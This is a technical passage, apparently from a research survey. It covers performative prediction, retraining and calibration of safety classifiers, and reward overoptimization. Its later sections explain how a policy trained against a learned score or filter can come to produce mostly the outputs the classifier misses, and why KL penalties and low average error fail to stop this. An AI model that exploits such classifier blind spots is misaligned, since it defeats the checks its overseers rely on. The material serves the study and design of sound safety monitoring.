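The data may also react abruptly. Suppose the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Such jumps can arise whenever someone acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell just below the cutoff for extra help were much more likely to graduate than those just above it. A safety filter also applies a cutoff, so whether trained policies satisfy the sensitivity condition has to be tested empirically.

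The conditions guarantee convergence, but retraining may also converge without them. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrains a credit model on 18,357 applicants, who adjust three of their ten features to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. Of the sensitivities tested, only 0.01 was low enough for the theorem to apply. A variant that takes one small gradient descent step per deployment also settled for weak reactions, although none of its settings met the corresponding condition.

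### How far a stable model is from an optimal one

In the video example, the stable prediction is also optimal, provided that the prediction changes only the average viewing time and not its spread. In general, the two can differ. Suppose the platform predicts whether a visitor will click on the video, and a prediction of θ between 0 and 1 leads to a click with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ. The stable prediction is still 0.6, with an average squared error of 0.24. A prediction of 1 leads to a click with probability 0.8 and has an average squared error of 0.20, the lowest possible. This prediction overstates the probability of a click, but its error is lower because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

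Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two kinds of model. If the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most K when the data point moves by one unit, then:

distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2Kε/γ

The bound follows from comparing two effects of moving a distance d away from the stable model. The move raises the loss on the stable model's own data by at least γd²/2, while the accompanying change in the data can lower the loss by at most Kεd. The move can reduce the overall loss only if the decrease is at least as large as the increase, so d is at most 2Kε/γ. In the click example, K = 1 and γ = 2, so the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. If the sensitivity ε were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the bound would be 0.1 and the distance about 0.02.

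So when the data change only slightly in response to the model, a stable model is nearly optimal. This is useful because finding the optimum directly can be hard. Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative risk can curve downwards even when all the conditions for retraining to converge hold, and in that case the usual minimization methods fail.

### A stable classifier with a high miss rate

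Stability and optimality both compare a classifier with others in its class, and all of these may be poor. Suppose the safety classifiers in a class can detect only whether a text contains openly harmful wording. Suppose also that, among the reference policy's 10,000 outputs in the running example, the 590 rejected outputs contain such wording, while the 9,400 safe outputs and the 10 misses do not. The best classifier in the class rejects texts with such wording and accepts the rest, so it makes 10 errors.

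In the earlier case, training eliminates the rejected outputs and raises the miss rate to 9.6%. The developer then labels 10,000 new outputs and retrains the classifier. Because none of these outputs contains openly harmful wording, the classifier must treat them all alike. Accepting them all causes 962 errors and rejecting them all causes 9,038, so the retrained classifier accepts them. Retraining therefore leaves the classifier unchanged, which makes it performatively stable, even though its miss rate is 96 times as high as in the original test.

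The result depends on how the developer weighs the two kinds of error. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, accepting everything gives a weighted error of 9,620 and rejecting everything gives 9,038, so the retrained classifier rejects every output. Moving away from the reference policy then has no benefit, so the next policy's outputs look like the original 10,000. The original classifier is again the best on those outputs, and the cycle repeats. The same thing happens with equal weights in the case with 51.5% misses, because the misses outnumber the safe outputs. In both cases the class contains no stable classifier.

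A developer who reaches a stable point can at least measure the miss rate there, since redeploying the same classifier doesn't change the data. The same property makes coverage guarantees possible at a stable point. But the measured rate may be unacceptable, and more retraining within the same class of classifiers won't lower it. A classifier that agreed with the true label on every output would be both stable and optimal, however the policy reacted. The high miss rate in the example therefore comes from a class too simple to tell misses from safe outputs.

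### Neural networks

Neural networks can represent much more complicated rules, but their loss is not convex in their parameters, so the 2020 theorem doesn't apply to them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) replaces the conditions on parameters with conditions on predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, even when the prediction comes from a neural network. The change also suits the data, because people and policies react to a classifier's verdicts, regardless of the parameters that produced them.

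In exchange, the distribution has to react more gently. Mofakhami and colleagues require the chi-squared divergence between the distributions that two models produce to be at most ε times the average squared difference between the models' predictions. This divergence is finite only if every data point possible under one model is also possible under the other. Their theorem also requires that no input become more than C times rarer than before deployment, and that the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction never exceed some bound M. Retraining then converges if √(Cε) × M/γ is less than 1. They show that bounding the Wasserstein distance instead would not guarantee convergence, by constructing a case in which retraining alternates between two models for any value of ε.

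This result assumes that the average of any two models in the class is also in the class, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. For real networks trained on squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues prove only that retraining comes close to a stable classifier, and the factor that must stay below 1 is twice as large. How close retraining comes depends on how well the networks can approximate the ideal predictor.

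Mofakhami and colleagues' main illustration resembles a safety filter. When a social media platform rejects a post, the author often rewords it and tries again. They model this by replacing each rejected post with a new random draw and setting the probability of rejection to the model's prediction plus a constant r. The convergence factor for squared error is then (1 − r)/r, which is below 1 only if r exceeds one half. For real networks, r has to exceed two thirds. Because r is also the lowest probability of rejection that any post can have, the guarantee covers only filters that reject even the most harmless posts more than half the time. In simulations with credit data and small networks, retraining settled at r = 0.7 and r = 0.9, as the theorem predicts. Practical filters reject far fewer harmless texts, and for them the theorem doesn't establish whether retraining settles.

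### Using data from earlier rounds

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) removed C from this condition by measuring differences in prediction on the deployed data. It also showed that no better general guarantee is possible for retraining on the latest data alone, because for some problems the distance to the stable model shrinks no faster than the guaranteed rate, and above the limit retraining never settles for some problems. The same is true of the original factor, εβ/γ.

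However, developers rarely discard their old data. Suppose a navigation service predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road if the prediction is high, so that a prediction of θ leads to an average delay of 0.3 − θ hours. Retraining on only the latest round produces predictions of 0, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and so on. If the service instead gives equal weight to the last two rounds, the predictions are 0, 0.3, 0.15, 0.075, 0.19, 0.17 and eventually settle at 0.15. Averaging works here because each round overshoots in the opposite direction from the last, but it wouldn't stop the runaway growth in the video example.

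Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging the last two rounds raises the limit on the convergence factor from 1 to about 1.155 when C is close to 1, without changing the stable points. They also prove that, under the 2020 conditions, no weighting of past rounds can guarantee a factor lower than half of εβ/γ. This leaves open whether some other weighting does much better than the two-round average. In a credit simulation, using two rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each early deployment, and longer windows brought smaller gains.

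### Stability without conditions on the data

Farina and Perdomo removed all conditions on the distribution map, so the data can change by any amount, and abruptly, in response to a model. However, their stable solution is a random mixture of models. A mixture is stable if its average loss, with each model evaluated on the data it causes, is no higher than the loss of any single model on all of those data combined.

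Their proof uses online learning, in which an algorithm picks a model in each round and then receives new data. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Some algorithms guarantee that the regret per round approaches zero, even if an adversary chooses the data after seeing the model. This guarantee also covers a population that reacts to the model, because the population can't cause more regret than the worst such adversary. Farina and Perdomo therefore take the models from all T rounds, give each the same probability, and show that this mixture is stable in expectation, up to an error equal to the regret divided by T. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

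The example of an outcome that jumps at one half shows why a mixture of models can succeed when no single model does. If the developer retrains on all past outcomes, the prediction is their average. The next outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half, which raises the average, and 0 otherwise, which lowers it. The predictions approach one half and the two outcomes become about equally common, so one half is the best prediction for that data. Yet a model that always predicted exactly one half would cause only zeros, so it would not be stable.

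Randomizing also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is sufficiently above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

The mixture result is of limited use for a safety classifier because it assumes that the data react to whichever model the developer draws. The developer would have to train a separate policy against each saved version of the classifier, then pick a version at random and deploy it with its own policy. A single policy trained against all the versions at once would learn to optimize against their average score, and the theorem does not cover the resulting output distribution. The known regret bounds that Farina and Perdomo use also require losses that are convex in the parameters,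 which excludes neural networks. A stable mixture, like a stable classifier, can also have a high miss rate if every model in the class does.

### What retraining preserves

These results establish when retraining settles but give little information about what the final model has learned. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* addresses this by dividing the average outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model, called the stable signal, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. In the video example, the stable signal is the 0.3 hours that visitors would watch without promotion, and ε is the strength of the feedback.

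Penalizing large predictions can preserve the signal even when feedback is strong. With a penalty of λ times the squared prediction, each round replaces θ with (0.3 + εθ)/(1 + λ), which settles as long as ε is less than 1 + λ. With ε = 1.5 and λ = 1, the prediction settles at 0.6 instead of growing without limit. A second video with a signal of 0.2 would settle at 0.4, so the predictions keep the ranking and ratio of the two signals. But the predictions are too low, because a prediction of 0.6 now leads to 1.2 hours of viewing. A safety classifier retrained this way might still rank outputs correctly, but the developer would need to reset its threshold.

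The ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong everywhere. Without a penalty, a video with a signal of 0.3 and feedback of 0.8 settles at 1.5, while one with a signal of 0.4 and feedback of 0.2 settles at 0.5, so the video with the weaker signal is wrongly ranked higher.

Under covariate shift, the true labels don't depend on the safety classifier, so the feedback is zero. The same analysis then implies that retraining finds the right answer in one round, however far the policy has moved, because changing how often an output appears doesn't change the best prediction for it. This assumes that the classifier can represent any rule, that labelled data is unlimited, and that the policy could still produce any output. The shift would be harmless under those conditions, but in practice the misses that matter come from outputs that the classifier can't distinguish from safe ones,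 or that were too rare in its training data for it to learn.

Feedback returns if the developer saves money by letting the old classifier label some of the new data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* analyses a similar loop in language models trained partly on text from their predecessors. Applied to a classifier, the formula implies that if people label a fifth of each new dataset and the previous version's predicted probabilities supply the remaining labels, the original errors shrink by a fifth per round, leaving about 11% after ten rounds. If the developer also keeps all the earlier data and adds an equal amount each round, about 66% remain after ten rounds. Keeping old data can stop a classifier from swinging back and forth, but if earlier versions supplied most of the labels, it also preserves their mistakes.

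## Error bounds that allow for the classifier's own effect on the data

Retraining can settle on a classifier that still misses many unsafe outputs, so the developer also needs a bound on the final miss rate. In the simplest case, the developer freezes the policy and the classifier, draws new outputs from the final system and has people label them. If none of 3,000 such outputs is a miss, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%. This bound holds however far training moved the policy, so it requires no theory of how the policy reacts to the classifier.

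Fresh labels can also set a new threshold. The labelled outputs and the system's future outputs come from the same distribution, so ordinary conformal calibration applies. This holds whether or not retraining had converged, and however strongly the policy reacted to earlier classifiers.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) reports tests of a fixed model that predicts a robot's movements, with prediction ranges meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Without correction, the ranges contained the outcome only 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0% of the time as the robot's data moved away from the calibration data. Reweighting the calibration data with estimated density ratios raised this to between 90.6% and 91.8%.

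A valid threshold may still reject too many outputs to be useful. In the earlier example, training raised the miss rate to 9.6%, so 10,000 new outputs would include about 962 misses. A tolerance of 0.1% allows only nine. If the classifier's scores can't separate the misses from the safe outputs, the new threshold has to reject more than 99% of all outputs.

### When something reacts to the new threshold

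The guarantee from fresh labels also requires that the data not change in response to the threshold chosen from those labels. A filter placed after a frozen policy usually meets this condition, because changing the filter doesn't change what the policy writes. The condition fails if the developer trains the policy against the new threshold, or if users start rephrasing blocked requests.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example from control engineering in which recalibration makes a safe system unsafe. A controller must keep a quantity x at or above zero. According to its model, a positive input raises x, but it actually lowers x. The engineer collects test runs with a constant negative input. In these runs x only grows, so all of them are safe. The engineer then measures the model's errors and gives the controller a safety margin that covers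 nearly all of them.

Near zero, the margin makes the controller apply a positive input at least as large as the margin itself, and the real x falls below zero. The model's error at that point is at least twice the margin. Increasing the margin increases both the input and the error, so no margin is large enough. The original calibration was correct for the test runs, but the margin changes the controller's behaviour, which changes the errors.

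Guarantees for systems that keep adapting therefore need some limit on how strongly the data react.

### Performative Risk Control

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a threshold that is certain to be safe and relaxes it in small steps, while the underlying model stays fixed. Let λ be the strictness of the threshold, from 0 to 1. The average loss on any fixed data must never rise as λ increases, and it must be zero at λ = 1. A safety filter that rejects everything at λ = 1 meets the second requirement because it has no misses.

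In each round, the developer deploys the current threshold, waits for the data to react and labels a new sample. The next threshold is the most permissive one that satisfies:

empirical loss + c + τ × (old λ − new λ) ≤ α

The empirical loss is the average loss the new threshold would have had on the latest sample. The confidence width, c, allows for sampling error. The last term allows for the reaction to the new threshold, which isn't in the sample because it hasn't happened yet.

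Suppose α is 0.05, c is 0.01, τ is 0.5 and the empirical loss is zero. Then 0.01 plus half the change in the threshold λ can be at most 0.05, so λ can move by at most 0.08. If the next sample has a loss of 0.02 at the new threshold and at nearby ones, λ can then move by at most 0.04.

The rule works only if τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, ε, which is the most the distribution of losses can change, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in λ when all losses are calculated at the same threshold. A step of size d can therefore raise the average loss by at most εd through the reaction. The rule ensures, with high probability, that the loss before the reaction is at most α − τd. The loss after the reaction is then at most α − (τ − ε)d, which does not exceed α when τ ≥ ε. If the true sensitivity in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, the first step could raise the loss to 0.09,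 almost twice the tolerance.

The developer chooses the acceptable chance of failure, δ, and the method divides it among the possible rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss stays within the tolerance at every step, both immediately after the threshold changes and after the data have shifted in response. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration samples, or only at the end.

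The method also limits how cautious the final threshold can be. The developer chooses a margin, Δα, and the procedure stops when a step is no larger than (Δα − 2c)/(2τ). The final loss is then at least α − Δα. With c = 0.01, τ = 0.5 and Δα = 0.03, the procedure continues only while its steps are larger than 0.01, so it takes at most about 100 rounds to cover the whole range. Allowing more rounds makes c larger, because each round gets a smaller share of δ. If no combination of step size and number of rounds works, the method keeps the original safe threshold.

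### The credit experiments

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers, of whom about 10,000 later fell seriously behind on payments. A simple model predicted this risk. Applicants whose predicted risk was below a cutoff were approved automatically, and the rest went to a human reviewer. The loss was the share of all applicants who were approved automatically and then fell behind, which corresponds to the miss rate of a safety classifier.

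In the simulation, applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever this was enough to get approval. The first experiment used a subset with similar numbers of good and bad borrowers, 2,000 labels per round, a tolerated loss of 30% and a 10% chance of failure. Li and colleagues calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. The final loss stayed within the tolerance when τ was above this value, as the theorem predicts, but also when τ was 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0. The share of runs that ended outside the intended range rose above 10% only when τ was lowered to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. The method was more cautious than necessary because the calculated sensitivity is a worst case over all thresholds. Higher values of τ also led to longer runs.

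A second experiment kept the original share of bad borrowers, 6.4%, and controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses. The sensitivity fell to at most 0.205, but τ had to be ten times as large, because an average over the worst tenth can magnify a change tenfold. With 10,000 labels per round and a tolerance of 25%, the runs ended within the intended range.

These tolerances are hundreds of times larger than the 0.1% in the running example. A step can never be larger than α/τ, so with a tolerance of 0.1% and a τ of 0.205, no step could exceed 0.005, and relaxing the threshold by half its range would take more than 100 rounds. For a safety classifier used in training, each round could require training another policy and labelling thousands of its outputs.

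The larger problem is that the developer rarely knows the sensitivity. Li and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to choose a high enough τ. If τ is too low, the next labelled sample will probably show the excess loss, but only after the unsafe threshold has been in use. If the data change abruptly when the threshold changes slightly, no finite τ is high enough.

For a policy, the developer can often avoid assuming a limit on sensitivity. Loan applicants react only after the bank deploys its threshold, but a policy reacts during training, which the developer can do in private. The developer can train a policy against the proposed threshold, label a sample of its outputs and release the policy only if the miss rate is acceptable. Density ratios may reduce the number of labels needed. Guo and colleagues note that their reweighting method can also handle changes in the mix of inputs if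 the developer can quantify them. The developer must still assume a limit on sensitivity for reactions that occur only after release, such as users learning which requests get through.

### From the final system to the equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro want a different guarantee that holds at equilibrium, meaning on the data produced by a performatively stable classifier. Their method returns a set of possible labels for each input, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. A safety system could accept an output when the set contains only "safe", reject it when the set contains only "unsafe", and ask a person when it contains both. Every miss is then a failure of coverage, so coverage of at least 1 − α keeps the miss rate at or below α.

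Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, measures how much the data change in response to the classifier. The distribution map is L-sensitive if the data distributions under any two classifiers a distance d apart differ by at most Ld in total variation. This measure suits the purpose because coverage is the probability of an event.

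Their transfer theorem concerns a classifier at a distance d from the stable one. The developer deploys it, collects fresh labels and calibrates its prediction sets. On the equilibrium data, those sets then have coverage of at least:

1 − α − Ld

Fresh calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α on the data that the deployed classifier produces. The equilibrium data differ from that data by at most Ld in total variation, so coverage can fall by at most Ld.

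With L = 0.5 and d = 0.02, coverage falls by at most one percentage point. That is minor for a coverage target of 90%, but if the tolerated miss rate is 0.1%, the actual rate could reach 1.1%, eleven times the tolerance.

The first step of the proof is ordinary recalibration on the final system. If the developer stops retraining at that point, this step alone provides the whole guarantee, and neither L nor the distance from equilibrium matters. The second step is useful only if the system keeps moving towards equilibrium after the last calibration. The theorem assumes L is below 1, but the proof never uses this assumption.

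The theorem also assumes that the data change in response to the classifier but not to the threshold set by calibration. Performative Risk Control covers the opposite case, in which the model is fixed and the data change in response to the threshold. Neither result directly covers a developer who retrains the classifier and also trains the policy against each new threshold.

Finally, the theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that stable models exist under mild assumptions, but in their setting the parameters can vary continuously and the data react gradually. In the earlier example with classifiers that detect only openly harmful wording, just changing the penalty for a miss left no stable classifier.

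### Why L = 1 is a limit

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee useful coverage at equilibrium for every distribution map with L ≥ 1. They count coverage as useful only if the method sometimes excludes a label, because a set of every possible label always contains the correct one.

The proof compares two environments that look almost identical. Suppose a platform predicts the probability that a visitor will click on a video. In the first environment, the true probability is always 0.00001 higher than the prediction, up to a maximum of 0.99999. In the second, it is always 0.00001 lower, down to a minimum of 0.00001. In both, the true probability moves one for one with the prediction, so L is 1.

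Retraining slowly raises the prediction in the first environment and lowers it in the second. At equilibrium, almost every visitor clicks in the first and almost none in the second, so a set containing only "click" is valid in the first and a set containing only "no click" is valid in the second. But after 10,000 visits, there is at most a 20% chance that even one visitor would have behaved differently in the two environments. A method that has to be right in both must therefore include both outcomes in its set, which gives the platform no information.

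The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that covers every possible environment, but it doesn't imply that calibration will fail in a particular environment where L exceeds 1. A few million visits would be enough to tell these two environments apart, but for any number of visits there is another pair whose difference is too small for that many visits to detect.

The failure also occurs only at equilibrium. Suppose the platform stops retraining at a prediction of 0.99999. Visitors then click with a probability of at least 0.99998 in both environments, so a set containing only "click" is valid for the system in use. In the second environment, the platform would need about 100,000 more rounds of retraining to reach the equilibrium at which this set fails. Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that when L is at least 1, the remedy is to reduce L rather than collect more data. That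 seems right for a system that has to keep adapting, but a developer who can freeze the system could do that instead.

The proof may not apply to safety classifiers, because it uses a single input whose label changes with the prediction. This problem doesn't arise if the true rule gives every text a fixed label and the classifier receives the whole text. It can return if the classifier receives only some features of the text, because safe and unsafe outputs may then have the same features, and the policy can change their proportions.

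The value of L depends on how the developer measures the distance between classifiers. In the video example, measuring predictions in percentage points instead of on a scale from 0 to 1 changes L from 1 to 0.01, although the environment is the same. A developer who estimates that L is below 1 can therefore conclude that the system is safe only if the estimate uses the same distance as the theorem.

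The convergence factor from the previous section, εβ/γ, doesn't have this problem, because β and γ also change with the units. It too has a limit near 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a stable model can be intractable above that limit, even with squared loss and data that react linearly. But this limit applies to finding an equilibrium, and doesn't prevent a developer from calibrating a system that has already reached one.

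Mahrous and Di Pietro also distinguish coverage from correct probabilities. They cite a 2025 result by Perdomo showing that predicted probabilities can match outcomes on average across many subgroups, however strongly the predictions affect the data. The two results are compatible because a model can give accurate probabilities without being able to rule out any label.

### How much more data feedback requires

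When L is below 1, coverage at equilibrium is possible, but Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that it needs more data. Suppose the probability of a click is a + 0.9θ, where θ is the prediction. The stable prediction is 0.50 when a = 0.05 and 0.51 when a = 0.051. This change in a raises the click probability by only 0.001 at any fixed prediction, but by 0.01 at equilibrium, because feedback multiplies the difference by 1/(1 − L), which is 10 here.

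Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so measuring something ten times as precisely takes 100 times as much data. Mahrous and Di Pietro's lower bound on the excess failure of coverage is on the order of 1/((1 − L)√n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the total number of labels. For a fixed excess, the number of labels therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², which they call the "price of performativity". This factor is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when L is 0.9.

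The proof of this lower bound doesn't show that a shortage of data is what makes methods miss the coverage target. It uses two environments like those above and sets the target between their two equilibrium probabilities. In one environment, a set containing only "click" just meets the target. In the other, it just misses, and a set containing only "no click" misses by much more. Only a set with both outcomes would be valid there, but the theorem excludes methods that return it. Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge in the proof that no informative set is valid in that environment. A method with unlimited data that knew exactly which environment it was in would therefore still miss the target. The rate may well be right, though, because the feedback does magnify errors in locating the equilibrium.

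The extra labels are also needed only for a guarantee at equilibrium. A developer who freezes the system and calibrates it on fresh labels needs no more labels than for any other fixed distribution.

### Two algorithms and their tests

Mahrous and Di Pietro propose two algorithms that retrain the classifier repeatedly and then calibrate it on a fresh sample. The first works with a finite list of classifiers and divides the labels equally among the rounds. With 100,000 labels and L = 0.5, it uses 17 rounds of retraining with about 5,600 labels in each. With L = 0.9, it needs 110 rounds, with only about 900 labels in each. Splitting the data this way increases the number of labels needed, which grows with 1/(1 − L)³.

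The second algorithm, for classifiers with continuous parameters, retrains until the effect of the starting point has faded, then averages the parameters of the next several classifiers to reduce sampling noise. This removes the extra penalty, but it requires essentially the same conditions as the convergence theorem for repeated retraining, which exclude most neural networks.

| L | Labels needed, relative to L = 0: lower bound | Labels needed, relative to L = 0: first algorithm | Labels in the simulation of the second algorithm (fitted curve) |
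|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 204 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 525 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 37 | 1,286 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 | not tested |

The guarantee for the first algorithm appears to need a further condition. Suppose the platform can predict only 0, 0.5 or 1, and these predictions lead to click probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. L is 0.8, and 0.5 is the only stable prediction. But if the platform starts at 0, the best prediction for the resulting data is 1, and once it deploys 1, the best prediction is 0, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This example meets the theorem's stated conditions, but the proof assumes that each round far from equilibrium reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, which is false here. With much more closely spaced predictions, retraining would end up close to 0.5.

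The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which outcomes follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the prediction. Mahrous and Di Pietro recorded how many labels the second algorithm needed before its coverage was within two percentage points of the 90% target. This number was roughly a constant plus a multiple of 1/(1 − L)². Because of the constant, raising L from 0 to 0.5 multiplied the fitted number by about 2.6 instead of 4. A second simulation supported the transfer theorem. When the product Ld was small, coverage depended mostly on it and stayed above the theoretical minimum.

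They also simulated the case of L = 1 with pairs of environments that became more alike as the sample grew. With 5,000 or more labels, the algorithm returned both outcomes in over 99.7% of runs. It kept its coverage but gave no useful information, as the theorem predicts for a cautious method.

The most realistic test used the same credit dataset as Li and colleagues, with simulated applicants who changed their features to get a better prediction. As manipulation increased, coverage fell well below the 90% target for a standard conformal method calibrated on data from before the applicants reacted. The second algorithm kept coverage close to 90%, with wider prediction intervals. But unlike the standard method, it both retrained the model towards equilibrium and calibrated it on fresh data. By the first step of the transfer theorem, fresh calibration alone would have restored coverage for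 whichever model was in use. The experiment didn't test fresh calibration alone, so it is weak evidence that seeking the equilibrium was necessary. The work is also new, and Mahrous and Di Pietro plan to release their code only when the paper is accepted.

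## The third view: treat the optimizer as an adversary

Except where the developer collects fresh labels, the guarantees so far depend on limiting either how far the policy moves or how strongly the data react to the classifier. A more pessimistic approach is to assume that optimization will find any misses within its reach, as an attacker would. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the optimizer favours high scores and some outputs score highly because the classifier is wrong about them.

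*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is a statistical survey of training in which a learned model of people's preferences supplies the reward. It points out that good accuracy on held-out data is not enough, because the errors that matter after training are on the outputs the optimizer selects, and these may be rare or absent in that data.

Some policies could produce only misses, so an adversarial guarantee has to restrict which policies are allowed. Capping the density ratio at B does this, and the first view's ceiling of B × m is also the worst an adversary could achieve. The two views differ on whether developers will accept a B low enough to be useful, and on whether to trust anything weaker, such as a KL penalty or a good average score.

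### Low average error and high regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed methods that sample responses from a reference policy and use a learned score to choose among them. Their result uses three quantities:

- The error, ε², is the average squared difference between the score and the true value, over outputs of the reference policy.
- The regret is how far the average true value of the chosen outputs falls short of that of some better comparison policy.
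- The coverage, C, is the comparison policy's average density ratio, which equals 1 + χ². It is large when the reference policy rarely produces the outputs that the comparison policy favours.

They proved that for any selection method, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a case in which the regret is at least ¼√(C × ε²). So if C is large enough, the regret can be large even when the error is small.

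For example, suppose almost all outputs have a true value of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Two rare kinds of output, A and B, each make up one in 1,000 and also score 0.5. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but it's impossible to tell which from the scores. The average squared error is only 0.0005. A policy that always produced the better kind would achieve 1. A method that uses only the scores can't guarantee more than 0.5, so its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. If A and B were ten times rarer, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

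In this example the method misses an opportunity, but it can avoid harm by leaving the reference policy unchanged. A misleading score is more worrying for safety. Suppose ordinary outputs have a true value of 0.9 and score 0.9, while one output in 1,000 has a true value of 0 and scores 1. The average squared error is 0.001. A policy that maximizes the score produces only the worthless outputs, so optimization reduces the average true value from about 0.9 to 0.

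A KL penalty delays this failure. At the exact optimum, the odds of the worthless kind grow by a factor of exp(0.1/η), where 0.1 is its advantage in score. That kind makes up 0.27% of outputs at η = 0.1, 13% at η = 0.02 and 96% at η = 0.01. For any fixed η, a sufficiently accurate classifier is safe, because the penalty caps the density ratio at exp(1/η). But the original miss rate must shrink exponentially as 1/η grows. To guarantee a miss rate below 1% at η = 0.1, it would have to be below one in 2.2 million.

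The penalty also doesn't correct for a shortage of labels. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) constructs a case in which the preference data contain many comparisons of a good choice and few of a bad one. Chance errors in those few comparisons can make the bad choice look better, and the paper proves that staying close to the initial policy doesn't reliably prevent training from favouring the bad choice. The problem is less severe when the labelled outputs are a random sample from the reference policy, because outputs that are rare in the data are then usually rare under that policy too.

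*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives an upper bound on regret with a similar structure, based on the remaining error on the labelled outputs and a coverage factor. This factor can be arbitrarily large if the policy often produces outputs that the labelled sample rarely includes. The paper therefore recommends choosing which outputs to label so that the factor stays small.

The scores may not show that anything is wrong. In best-of-n selection, the chosen output scores higher than a newly sampled one with probability n/(n + 1), ignoring ties. For n = 64 that is 98.5%, whether or not the scores are accurate. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts this steady improvement with the regret, which can grow in proportion to √n.

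### Why the largest errors matter most

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed that the effect depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They treat a score as the sum of a true value and an error, and model optimization as keeping only the highest-scoring outputs.

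Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors are independent of them and average 0.1. The errors follow either an exponential distribution or a power law in which the chance of an error larger than x is (1/(15x))³ for any x above 1/15. The table gives the average true value of the selected outputs.

| Outputs selected by score | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
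| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Top one in a million | 0.90 | 0.54 |

An output with true value g passes a threshold t only if its error is at least t − g. With exponential errors, requiring another 0.1 of error always reduces the chance of passing by the same factor. At any threshold above 1, an output worth 1 is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to pass as one worth 0, so stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm.

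With power-law errors, the advantage of good outputs disappears as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 1.5, an output worth 1 needs an error of 0.5 and an output worth 0 needs an error of 1.5, so the good output is 27 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 10, they need errors of 9 and 10, and the good output is only 1.4 times as likely to pass. Extreme scores are then almost entirely due to extreme errors, and the selected outputs are little better than a random sample.

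An ordinary test would favour the power-law classifier, because its average squared error is lower (0.013 against 0.020) and it does better when selection is mild. Its selected outputs are best when about the top 5% are selected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule of selecting no smaller a fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. Here ρ is 0.98, so the minimum is 20%, which is somewhat cautious. Under this rule, selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

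How reliably a very high score indicates a very good output depends on how heavy the tail of the errors is relative to that of the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both follow power laws and the true values have the heavier tail, very high scores mostly indicate very good outputs. This is unlikely to help a safety classifier, because safety has a maximum and so its true values can't have a heavy upper tail.

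### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. If the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the original chance of a score above t is 1/t³. If a policy makes scores above 1,000 appear in 1% of outputs instead of one in a billion, the average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.15 nats. Making scores above 100,000 appear in 0.01% of outputs raises the average by the same amount with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats. The divergence is smaller because more extreme scores can appear less often and still raise the average as much, while their original rarity affects the divergence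 only logarithmically. If scores were exponentially distributed with mean 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 12 nats.

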